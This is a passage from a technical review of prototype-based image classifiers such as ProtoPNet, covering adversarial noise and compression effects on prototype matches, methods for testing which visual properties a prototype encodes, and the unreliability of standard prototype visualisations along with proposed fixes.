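Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first half by trying to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, with the backbones ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. They then took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, and searched for noise $\delta$ that would maximize

$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k\in S'}s_k(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}s_k(\mathbf{x}+\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}.$$

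$s_k$ is the prototype's score at position $k$, $S$ is where the prototype originally matched, and $S'$ is where the experimenters wanted it to match. The constraint lets each color value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range, which is too little for a person to notice. The experimenters added noise only to the parts of the photograph that affected these scores.

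In the published examples, the best match moved from the head to a place such as the stomach, but the networks still predicted the correct species. The new scores were also high. Hoffmann and colleagues regard 4 as very high for these networks, and the sparrow's head in Chen and colleagues' example scored 3.954.

To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. They counted a success if noise could make at least one of the five match better somewhere else. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The criterion is lenient because any of the five prototypes and any new location count, so the figures don't mean that noise can nearly always move a head prototype's match to the stomach.

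Someone has to compute noise like this deliberately, with full access to the network. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", because researchers had long known that such noise can change a network's answer. Their new finding was that the explanation can become absurd while the answer stays right, so testing accuracy would not reveal the problem. Accuracy can miss other problems too. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that a bird classifier could keep an accuracy of about 85% with prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

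### Photographs with and without compression

The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of specially computed noise. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint marks that most people overlook. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200 at 20% quality, then trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. Such a mixture could arise in practice if someone collected photographs of different classes from different sources.

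They then took test photographs from the compressed species that the network classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and fed in the same photographs without compression. In their examples, the prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. The prototypes that matched best also generally changed when the compression was removed.

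Accuracy fell too. The last two columns of this table show networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with random compression on photographs of every species:

| Backbone | Test photos compressed as in training | Compression removed | Random compression in training: compressed test photos | Random compression in training: originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
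| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The drop from the first column to the second understates the effect of removing compression. Half of the species had no compression to remove, so their photographs are identical in both tests and the whole drop comes from the other half. Since the halves are about equally large, accuracy on the species with compressed photographs must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

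The networks had apparently learned to use the compression marks as a clue to the species, since the marks rule out half the candidates. With the same backbones and ordinary photographs, accuracy was only 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. But a user would have seen one bird's head beside another, a comparison that looks reasonable and shows no sign that compression mattered.

### How far the objection goes, and what helps

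Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution. They accept that ProtoPNets usually give understandable reasons and do not dispute that prototypes are useful. A person can easily notice an absurd match in bird images. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where people are less able to notice one and may be hoping to learn about a disease from the network. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as the graininess of ultrasound images, would have similar effects, but did not test this.

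They also tried two remedies and report that both reduce accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed photographs to the training data, cut the success rate of the first experiment from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8% respectively.

Random compression during training harms accuracy much less. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose by 0.6 percentage points with ResNet-18, and fell by 1.9 with ResNet-34 and by 0.1 with VGG-19. The similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. This remedy is worth using, but it works only against disturbances the designers anticipated.

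Khan and colleagues take a more general approach by limiting how much the backbone $f$ can magnify a change. A backbone is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{y})\|_2\le L\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|_2$$

for any two images $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$. Suppose the predicted class stays the same as long as an image's point moves by no more than $\epsilon$ in feature space. Then it also stays the same under any change to the image no larger than $\epsilon/L$. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $L=10$, for instance, the image can change by 0.05.

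To encourage a small $L$, Khan and colleagues make a noisy copy of each training image and penalize the network if the points for the image and its copy lie too far apart. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier was still 52.9% accurate under deliberate noise of up to 20% of the brightness range, while networks trained without the penalty failed almost completely. The penalty covers only a sample of possible changes, so it does not prove that the limit holds everywhere. The tests also used prototypes of whole, small images, not of bird parts.

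A Lipschitz limit would make it harder to produce a false match with faint noise and would keep nearly identical photographs close together. But it would not stop a network from placing two visibly different patches at the same point. Khan and colleagues mention that the most stable function is a constant one, which gives every image the same output. A network like that would score every patch as a perfect match for every other.

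### Similar in what respect?

Even when the network scores two patches as similar and a user agrees, the score and the user's judgment may depend on different features. The equivalence as stated would allow this, but the argument for it requires the features to be the same. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prototype showing a white pelican's head, which the network matches to a similar patch in a new photograph of a pelican. A user would accept the match, but the score doesn't show whether it depends on the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

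A guess about what the network treats as similar may well be wrong if it is based on how people judge similarity. People rely heavily on shape, while studies of image networks have variously found a bias toward texture, color or shape. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that ProtoPNet's features mainly encode generic shape and color rather than distinct parts of the object.

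Nauta and colleagues' solution is to change one property of a photograph at a time and see how much the score drops. They chose five properties that matter in human vision:

- For hue, they shift the color of every pixel, so that a blue bird might turn purple.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with a gray version of itself.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform gray of the same average brightness.
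- For shape, they bend the picture by shifting pixels along a wave, both horizontally and vertically.
- For texture, they apply a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps outlines.

The drops are comparable only if the changes are equally strong, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted the changes until each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in feature space. They also kept the changes modest, because a network may give erratic results on pictures unlike any in its training data.

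Suppose a prototype shows a seabird's red, webbed feet, and a new photograph matches it with a score of 6.0. The method makes five altered copies and measures the prototype's score at the same location in each. The importance of a property is the original score minus the new one. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Property changed | Score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 4.0 | 2.0 |
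| Texture | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Shape | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Saturation | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 5.9 | 0.1 |

In this photograph, the match depends mostly on the color red and hardly at all on the webbed shape. To describe the prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all training photographs, weighting each by its original score:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}=\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k},$$

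where $g_k$ is the prototype's score in photograph $k$ and $\hat g_k$ is its score after the change. The weights are necessary because many photographs contain nothing like the prototype. Imagine three photographs with original scores of 6, 4 and 0.5, in which changing the hue lowers the score by 2, 1 and 0. A plain average would be 1.0. The weighted average is $(12+4+0)/10.5\approx1.5$, because the photograph without red feet barely counts.

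Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 78.3% accuracy. Hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some prototypes and little for others, whereas saturation and contrast rarely mattered much. The results often matched what a person would guess from the picture, but not always. One prototype showed webbed feet, but hue was far more important than shape. Its best matches from other species confirmed this, since they had red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches were dark and light stripes around eyes of other colors.

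The method uses the network's own scores, so it has the advantage of not depending on a second model. It also showed that the same prototype can match different photographs for different reasons. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but it matched some test photographs mainly because of hue, texture or contrast.

One weakness of the method is that its five properties overlap, since smoothing away texture can also blur a shape. Another is that it makes the changes equally strong in feature space. If a network is very sensitive to color in general, the method uses a smaller change of hue, which hides part of that sensitivity. The results are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether a network relies more on color than on shape.

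Nauta and colleagues' statistical check is also doubtful. They report that importance scores from training and test photographs do not differ significantly, and support this with p-values close to zero. Such small p-values normally indicate a significant difference, although with 2,000 prototypes the difference could be tiny.

Finally, knowing that hue matters doesn't tell the user which hue matters. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *LucidPPN*, and their network addresses it by separating color from other visual features.

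### A separate branch for color

LucidPPN consists of two networks that work side by side. The first receives the photograph in shades of gray, so it can respond to shape and texture but not to hue. The second receives the photograph shrunk to a coarse grid and processes each cell of the grid separately, so it has the color at each place but no outlines or patterns. Each branch produces a map for every prototype, with values between 0 and 1, and LucidPPN multiplies the two maps position by position. The prototype's score is the highest product:

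$$r=\max_{i,j}\ z^{\text{shape}}_{ij}\,z^{\text{color}}_{ij}.$$

If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for color, the product is 0.18. The user sees both factors, so they can tell that the head matches the prototype in shape and texture but not in color. A species' total score is the average of these products over its prototypes.

Pach and colleagues also wanted every species' first prototype to show the same body part, its second to show another, and so on. They trained LucidPPN's gray branch to divide objects into the same parts as PDiscoNet, an existing network that learns these parts from class labels alone. Another loss term trains the gray branch to classify well by itself, so that the network doesn't rely on the color branch where shape and texture are enough.

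LucidPPN's accuracy relative to PIP-Net depends on the dataset. It scored lower on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) and dogs (79.4% against 80.8%), but higher on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% against 91.8%). The design also lets researchers measure how much color contributes. Adding the color branch raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on birds and 1.7 on flowers, but made no difference on cars, which come in many colors.

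Pach and colleagues then changed the hues in the bird photographs at random while keeping the brightness the same:

| Network | Original photographs | Hues changed |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's gray branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The result in the last row is guaranteed, since the gray branch cannot detect a change of hue. The first row is more informative because it shows that PIP-Net depended heavily on color, which its explanations did not reveal. Oddly, LucidPPN's color branch adds less than two points on normal photographs but takes away almost nine when the colors are wrong. For birds whose colors vary with age, sex or light, the gray branch might be the safer classifier.

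To test whether LucidPPN's explanations were clearer than PIP-Net's, Pach and colleagues asked 60 online workers to guess which of two species a network had predicted. The workers saw the prototypes for both species, but not the numerical scores. Those shown LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time and those shown PIP-Net's were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.044) and may be partly due to other features of the display, such as a drawing of a bird that marks the location of each part.

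LucidPPN leaves shape and texture mixed together, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge. If the gray branch finds a strong match on the belly, the user can't tell whether the match comes from the outline or the spots. Color is not quite fully separated either, because both branches receive brightness information. A difference between a black wing and a white one could affect either branch.

Elhadri and colleagues recommend going further, with separate prototypes for color, shape and texture. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a related approach for geographical data, in which a network gives each input channel its own prototypes and similarity scores. This works well if the channels already have names. Shape and texture are harder to separate because a photograph has no channel for either.

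### Several patches for one prototype

Showing more examples of a prototype can also make it clearer. One picture of a blue head could stand for blue or for heads, but if the next pictures show a blue wing and a blue tail, the prototype probably stands for blue. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called ProtoConcepts, which can modify ProtoPNet and several related networks.

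Projection ties each ProtoPNet prototype to a single training patch. One could simply display the ten nearest patches, but they would have different scores, and the prototype would still be only one of them. ProtoConcepts turns the prototype into a ball with a center $\mathbf{c}$ and a size $r$, and caps the score inside it:

$$s=\min\!\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right),\qquad d=\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}\|_2 .$$

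For example, if $r$ is 0.1, every patch within a squared distance of 0.1 from the center gets the same score, 2.40. All training patches in the ball therefore represent the prototype equally well, so the network can display any of them and projection is no longer necessary. During training, one loss term helps to fill the balls by pulling patches toward several prototypes of their species instead of only the nearest one. Another loss term keeps the balls small.

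If the balls start too small, many can end up containing no training patches. Ma and colleagues tried several initial sizes in a version based on ProtoPool, whose prototypes are shared between species, starting with about 200 prototypes. With the smallest size, only 61 prototypes contained any training patch, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a slightly larger size, 188 prototypes remained and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. They warn that if the balls are too large, the patches inside become too varied to have a common meaning.

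With suitable sizes, the method loses almost no accuracy. On birds, it scored between 0.9 percentage points lower and 1.2 points higher than the networks it modified. It also seems to help people predict the network's choices. In a test like Pach and colleagues', online workers guessed correctly 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet (p = 0.003). The ProtoPNet result is not distinguishable from chance.

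The hummingbirds show how extra pictures can correct a first impression. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed a prototype with a red throat, which is what a birdwatcher would look for. The modified network displayed several patches, and some of the throats were gray. Ma and colleagues conclude that this prototype stood for something broader, the gray head and the transition to the body. Their conclusion applies only to the modified network, since ProtoPNet was trained separately. ProtoPNet's prototype may have stood for the red throat, but a user couldn't have found out from one picture.

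Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoConcepts doesn't name what the patches have in common, and add that in some fields, such as mammography, there may be no word for it. Users also can't separate properties that always occur together by looking at several patches. If every patch in the ball shows an orange-and-black wing, the user doesn't know whether the color or the pattern was decisive. Nauta and colleagues' method could help, because it can change the color without changing the pattern.

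### Prototypes that can be turned back into images

Carmichael and colleagues tried to remove the source of the problem, which is that an ordinary backbone cannot be run backward. Their network, ProtoFlow, uses a normalizing flow, which is a neural network made of reversible steps. Every image corresponds to a point in feature space, and the reverse function $f^{-1}$ turns any point back into an image. ProtoFlow can therefore generate an image of a prototype instead of looking for a similar training photograph.

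The prototypes are also not single points but Gaussian clouds, and each class $y$ has $K$ of them. The network classifies an image by comparing how likely its point is under the clouds of each class:

$$P(y\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{y,k}\,\mathcal N\big(f(\mathbf{x});\boldsymbol\mu_{y,k},\boldsymbol\Sigma_{y,k}\big)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{c,k}\,\mathcal N\big(f(\mathbf{x});\boldsymbol\mu_{c,k},\boldsymbol\Sigma_{c,k}\big)} .$$

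Here $\pi$ is the weight of a cloud, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ are again its center and spread. A user can draw random points from a cloud and turn them into images to see what varies within a prototype and what stays the same. If the samples are all blue but differ in shape, the prototype represents the color blue.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of objects, ProtoFlow reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ProtoPNet. On birds it reached only 50.6%, compared with 76.4% for ProtoPNet. The comparison is not quite fair, because ProtoFlow received images of 64 × 64 pixels and ProtoPNet 224 × 224, and differences between sparrows are hard to see at the smaller size. But the low resolution is a limitation of ProtoFlow itself, which relies on pretrained flows that accept nothing larger.

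Carmichael and colleagues' most useful result is that judging a prototype by one picture can mislead. They trained two versions of ProtoFlow, one with an extra loss term that rewards giving the same answer for slightly altered copies of an image. With this term, the centers of the clouds looked like meaningful pictures, but random samples from the clouds were noise. Without it, the centers were blurry and uninformative while the samples looked like real members of the class, so a user who saw only the centers would have preferred the wrong version.

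Reversing the network gives an exact picture of a prototype, but the network's measure of similarity can still differ from people's. No two images share exactly the same point, but very different images can lie close together. Carmichael and colleagues found that an image of random noise, which no person would say looks like a bird, had a high likelihood under the prototypes. The likelihood fell when they began to replace the noise with pixels from a real photograph.

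ProtoFlow's prototypes also represent whole images. To find the part that matters, Carmichael and colleagues paste one small patch at a time into an average of all training images and measure its likelihood. They describe this method as approximate and applied after the fact, much like ProtoPNet's way of highlighting regions, which can also mark the wrong place. The samples have no names, so a user must work out what they have in common, as with ProtoConcepts.

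*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures how closely each input resembles its selected prototype using LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic metrics designed to agree with human judgments of similarity. It reports that its prototypes look more like the inputs than those of earlier networks do. The paper acknowledges that human ratings would be better, but they are expensive to collect on a large scale. A good score means that the two pictures look alike, which a user could check for herself, but it does not show that the network matched them because of the resemblance she sees.

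## Where the picture of a prototype comes from and when it misleads

A user checks a match by comparing two small pictures, but ProtoPNet compares lists of numbers, and a separate procedure then chooses which pixels to display. Projection ties each prototype to one position in the 7 × 7 grid of one training photograph, but it does not show which pixels produced the numbers at that position. The display procedure assumes which pixels did, and this assumption is often wrong, so a picture can show a twig when the score came mostly from the bird.

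### How 49 scores become a rectangle

To draw a prototype, Chen and colleagues run its training photograph through the finished network and take the prototype's activation map, a grid of 49 similarity scores. They enlarge this map to the size of the photograph, 224 × 224 pixels, by interpolating smoothly between the scores. Then they find the 5% of pixels with the highest values and cut out the smallest rectangle of the photograph that contains them all. They draw the box on a new photograph the same way.

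Since 224 divided by 7 is 32, the enlargement treats each score as if it came from a 32 × 32 pixel square. For example, the score in the second row and sixth column would come from pixel rows 33 to 64 and pixel columns 161 to 192.

The top 5% is always about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half such squares, whether the prototype responds to an eye or to a whole wing. If these pixels form one round spot, the rectangle is about 57 pixels wide. If the prototype scores almost equally at two distant positions, the rectangle must contain both and becomes much larger. With equal peaks at row 2, column 2 and at row 6, column 6, it covers more than half of the photograph, although the network uses only one of the two scores. A user who finds a head, a branch and a berry in the same box can't tell which of them produced the match.

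A small rectangle can also mislead. If the highest values lie on a strip of sky along a curved neck, the rectangle may show mostly neck, and the user will name the neck. The heat map gives a false impression too, as *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) points out. It appears to show a measured importance for every pixel, but it contains only 49 measured values.

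### Why a patch depends on pixels outside its square

The receptive field of a latent patch is the area of the photograph that can affect it. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of backbone for ProtoPNet, each layer computes its values from small windows of the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions. Two such layers together cover 5 × 5 pixels. Some layers also shrink the grid, and after that each step across the grid covers more of the photograph. The width $r_\ell$ of the receptive field at layer $\ell$ is therefore

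$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,s_1s_2\cdots s_{\ell-1},\qquad r_0=1,$$

where $k_\ell$ is the width of the layer's window and $s_i$ is the number of positions by which layer $i$ moves its window at each step.

For VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, this gives a receptive field 212 pixels wide at the final grid. A patch in the middle of the grid therefore depends on an area 44 times as large as the square that the enlargement assigns to it. Patches near the edge have smaller receptive fields because part of each falls outside the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculate that the receptive field covers an average of 52.5% of the photograph for VGG-16 and 70.4% for VGG-19. For most other backbones that prototype researchers use, it covers 100%.

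The patch might not even depend most on the pixels in its own square. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this with a network of two convolutional layers. Each layer copies the top-left value of its window and ignores the rest, so the image content moves down and to the right. If only the top-left pixel of a 3 × 3 image is bright, the output is a 2 × 2 grid in which only the bottom-right position is active. Enlarging that grid to the size of the image would highlight the bottom right, whose pixels had no effect on the result. The example is artificial, but it shows that enlargement can't be right for every network.

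The assumption is harder to defend for vision transformers, which mix information from across the whole image. Tomczyk and colleagues note that part-based transformers take the evidence for a part from the patches at its location and implicitly assume that the evidence originated there. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) found a related problem with a method that breaks down a trained network's features into named concepts. The method's maps picked out the matching object parts on convolutional networks, but on a transformer they looked more like general saliency maps or outlines.

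A user cannot notice any of this. If the box shows a striped head, she will describe the prototype as "striped head", even if the score also depended on a long tail or on the reeds behind the bird.

### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the score in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that uses prototypes as the questions in a decision tree. ProtoTree keeps only the highest of the 49 scores before enlarging the map. This avoids rectangles around several peaks but does not solve the problem of large receptive fields.

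They compared enlargement with two methods that trace a score back to individual pixels. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) works backward through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the values that contributed to it. SmoothGrads measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. They blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the score remained, which should be little if the method is good.

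They also used CUB's outlines of the birds to count pictures that show almost only background, meaning that the bird takes up less than 5% of the picture. These are the results for the prototypes' own pictures:

| Network | Score left, enlargement | Score left, PRP | Score left, random pixels | On background, enlargement | On background, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 41% | 39% | 77% | 15.4% | 10.0% |
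| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 39% | 31% | 77% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 98% | 78% | 99% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

For ProtoTree, enlargement was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. Nearly all of the model's apparent bias toward background came from the way the pictures were drawn, which would have led a user to conclude that about a third of its prototypes stood for background. Enlargement did even worse on new photographs, where it put 51.9% of the boxes on the background, compared with 0.5% for PRP.

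ProtoPNet did much better, but its photographs were cropped to the bird, so a misplaced box was less likely to miss the bird altogether. With VGG-19, a tenth of the pictures stayed on the background even with PRP's more accurate drawing, so some prototypes do rely on the background.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that the area that matters in practice can be far smaller than the receptive field. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of the photograph cut the average score by four-fifths. The same drop required blacking out about 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. This is encouraging for part prototypes because a patch that could depend on the whole photograph may depend mainly on one part. But blacking out a few crucial pixels can ruin a match even when many other pixels contributed to it, so the test does not show that the rest of the photograph is irrelevant.

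### Changing everything except the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, instead altered only the pixels outside the box. For every test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of values rather than the top 5%. They then searched, in 40 small steps, for changes outside the box that would lower the score. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same kind of deliberate noise, but here it was confined to the area that a user would consider irrelevant. If the box contained everything that affected the score, these changes could not alter it.

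ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and about 13 more prototypes of other species overtook the original one. The box also often moved. Sacha and colleagues found that, on average, 24% of the combined area of the old and new boxes lay in only one of them.

They also tried to fix the problem during training. They pass each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything hidden except the region that one prototype highlights. An extra loss term, $L_{\text{align}}=\|\mathbf{s}-\bar{\mathbf{s}}\|_2$, penalizes differences between that prototype's activation maps $\mathbf{s}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ from the two passes. In half of the training photographs, they cover one to six random rectangles with gray or noise so that the network learns to work without the covered parts.

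The table shows each network before and after the best version of this repair:

| Network | Box shift | Score lost | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
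| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

The figures describe a worst case, since an ordinary change of background would probably do less damage than noise computed to cause it. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a pixel outside one prototype's box may lie inside another's, where changing it should affect the prediction. The drop in score is the cleaner measure, but it is not quite comparable between networks, because ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that magnifies small changes near a close match and TesNet does not. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's stability mainly to its similarity measure, because removing the network's special loss terms changed little.

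The repair sacrifices little accuracy if its strength is well chosen. The second pass lengthens training by about 40% on average, while covering rectangles takes almost no extra time. For ProtoPNet, covering rectangles alone reduced the loss of score to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. Adding the loss term at full strength reduced the loss of score further but removed the gain in accuracy. At the same strength, ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4%. ProtoPool barely benefited. Since the receptive fields stay as large as before, a repaired network can still use distant pixels, though it has learned to rely on them less.

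*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes another repair through training. Early layers have small receptive fields, so their features stay tied to specific places in the image. A loss term pushes the deep layers to reproduce the early layers' pattern of similarities between positions, so that two positions with similar early features also have similar deep features. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues object that this network omits projection, so its prototypes no longer correspond exactly to patches of training photographs.

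### Making the receptive field smaller

PixPNet, by Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, limits which pixels a patch can depend on by taking features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of each patch, and PixPNet displays that area instead of a rectangle from an enlarged map. In the heat map, each pixel gets the highest score of any patch whose receptive field includes it.

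To test the new maps, the experimenters began with random noise and restored the pixels of the photograph one at a time, starting with those that the map ranked highest. The last two columns show how many pixels it took to recover the original similarity score:

| Backbone and last layer used | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB | Pixels needed, new map | Pixels needed, enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
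| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The new map needed fewer pixels with every backbone. PRP did poorly in this test, and with ResNet-50 it needed all of the pixels, compared with 72.8% for the new map. PRP had been the better method in most of Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of the methods evidently depends on the test.

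PixPNet is less accurate with a small receptive field. With a field covering 9.7% of the photograph, about 70 × 70 pixels or roughly the size of a bird's head in many photographs, it scored 75.3%. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field is 100% of the photograph. The paper presents PixPNet as the only network of its family that truly locates object parts, but by the paper's own standard, that claim cannot apply to the most accurate version. Comparisons with other networks are also slightly unfair to PixPNet, because its settings were chosen using separate validation photographs. In ProtoPNet's published code, accuracy on the test photographs influences the training, so its reported results may be a little too high.

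The method also doesn't show which pixels within the receptive field mattered. If the area contains a beak and a twig, the score may have come from the twig.

### Shapley values for single pixels

Wolf and colleagues leave the receptive field alone and calculate each pixel's contribution. Their method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. The participants here are pixels. For pixel $i$ in the set $P$ of all pixels, the value is

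$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\Big(\hat f(S\cup\{i\})-\hat f(S)\Big),$$

where $\hat f(S)$ is the network's output when only the pixels in $S$ are present and a neutral value replaces the others. The formula averages the difference that pixel $i$ makes over all orders in which the pixels could appear.

An image might have two pixels, A and B, and the output might be 0 with neither, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both. Pixel A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 2. Pixel B adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full output of 5. A pixel that never changes the output gets a value of zero, but an enlarged map does not guarantee this.

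The calculation can't be done exactly for a photograph, because the number of subsets doubles with every pixel. ProtoPFaith uses an approximation that takes about 90 minutes per photograph on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need about a year for CUB's roughly 5,800 test photographs. The method also requires changing ProtoPNet to remove the logarithm, so that the class scores are a weighted sum of the distances themselves.

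Wolf and colleagues removed pixels from the prototypes' source photographs in order of importance and measured how far the patches moved from the prototypes. On birds, the result was 3.72 with ProtoPFaith's order and 0.0004 with the enlarged map's. The direction of the difference is convincing, but the test suits a method that assigns a separate value to every pixel. An enlarged map gives neighboring pixels almost the same value, so it can't rank them meaningfully.

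ProtoPFaith's maps suggest that prototypes represent less distinct things than their pictures imply. For birds, the maps usually highlighted the head and body along with large areas of background. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, ProtoPNet's pictures lay almost entirely in the background, whereas ProtoPFaith's maps marked parts of the lungs. But all the X-ray prototypes also included general anatomy such as the heart and spine, so "lung" would not be an accurate name for them.

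The important pixels are scattered over the photograph, so they can no longer be cut out as one small picture. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are harder to interpret. The map is more accurate, but a user may be less able to say what it shows.

### Prototypes made of several movable pieces

Even a correctly placed rectangle is a poor fit for a curved horn or an outstretched wing. Several networks therefore build a prototype from smaller pieces. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, used four or nine pieces per prototype, which start in a square arrangement and can move apart to fit a bird's pose. The score at grid position $(a,b)$ is

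$$g_{a,b}=\sum_{m,n}\mathbf p_{m,n}^{\top}\,\mathbf z_{a+m+\Delta_1,\;b+n+\Delta_2}.$$

Each piece $\mathbf p_{m,n}$ has its usual place in the square, and the network uses the photograph to predict the offsets $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, which move the piece up or down and left or right. The grid has 14 × 14 positions, so each piece appears as a box of 16 × 16 pixels. During projection, all pieces of a prototype must come from the same training photograph. A loss term also pushes the pieces to differ, because Donnelly and colleagues found that movable pieces often duplicated one another without it.

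The movement does not always improve accuracy. With ResNet-50 and four pieces, the network scored 86.4% on full photographs with or without it, but with VGG-16 and nine pieces, the movement raised accuracy from 67.9% to 73.8%. All prototypes share the same offsets at a given position, so a wing prototype and a head prototype centered there have to deform in the same way.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduced ProtoViT, which applies a similar idea to transformers. It divides each prototype into sub-prototypes and matches them one by one, each to the most similar patch not already matched. Another rule keeps the matched patches next to each other. ProtoViT also learns to drop sub-prototypes that do not fit with the rest or contribute little to accuracy, so some prototypes have fewer than others.

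Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, went further by making each prototype a set of 4 to 12 vectors with no fixed arrangement. Their network uses 96 of these prototypes to tell male from female gazelles in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They took the patches of each training photograph that probably showed the animal, grouped similar ones, and chose typical groups as starting points for the prototypes. The backbone, a transformer called DINOv3, stays unchanged throughout.

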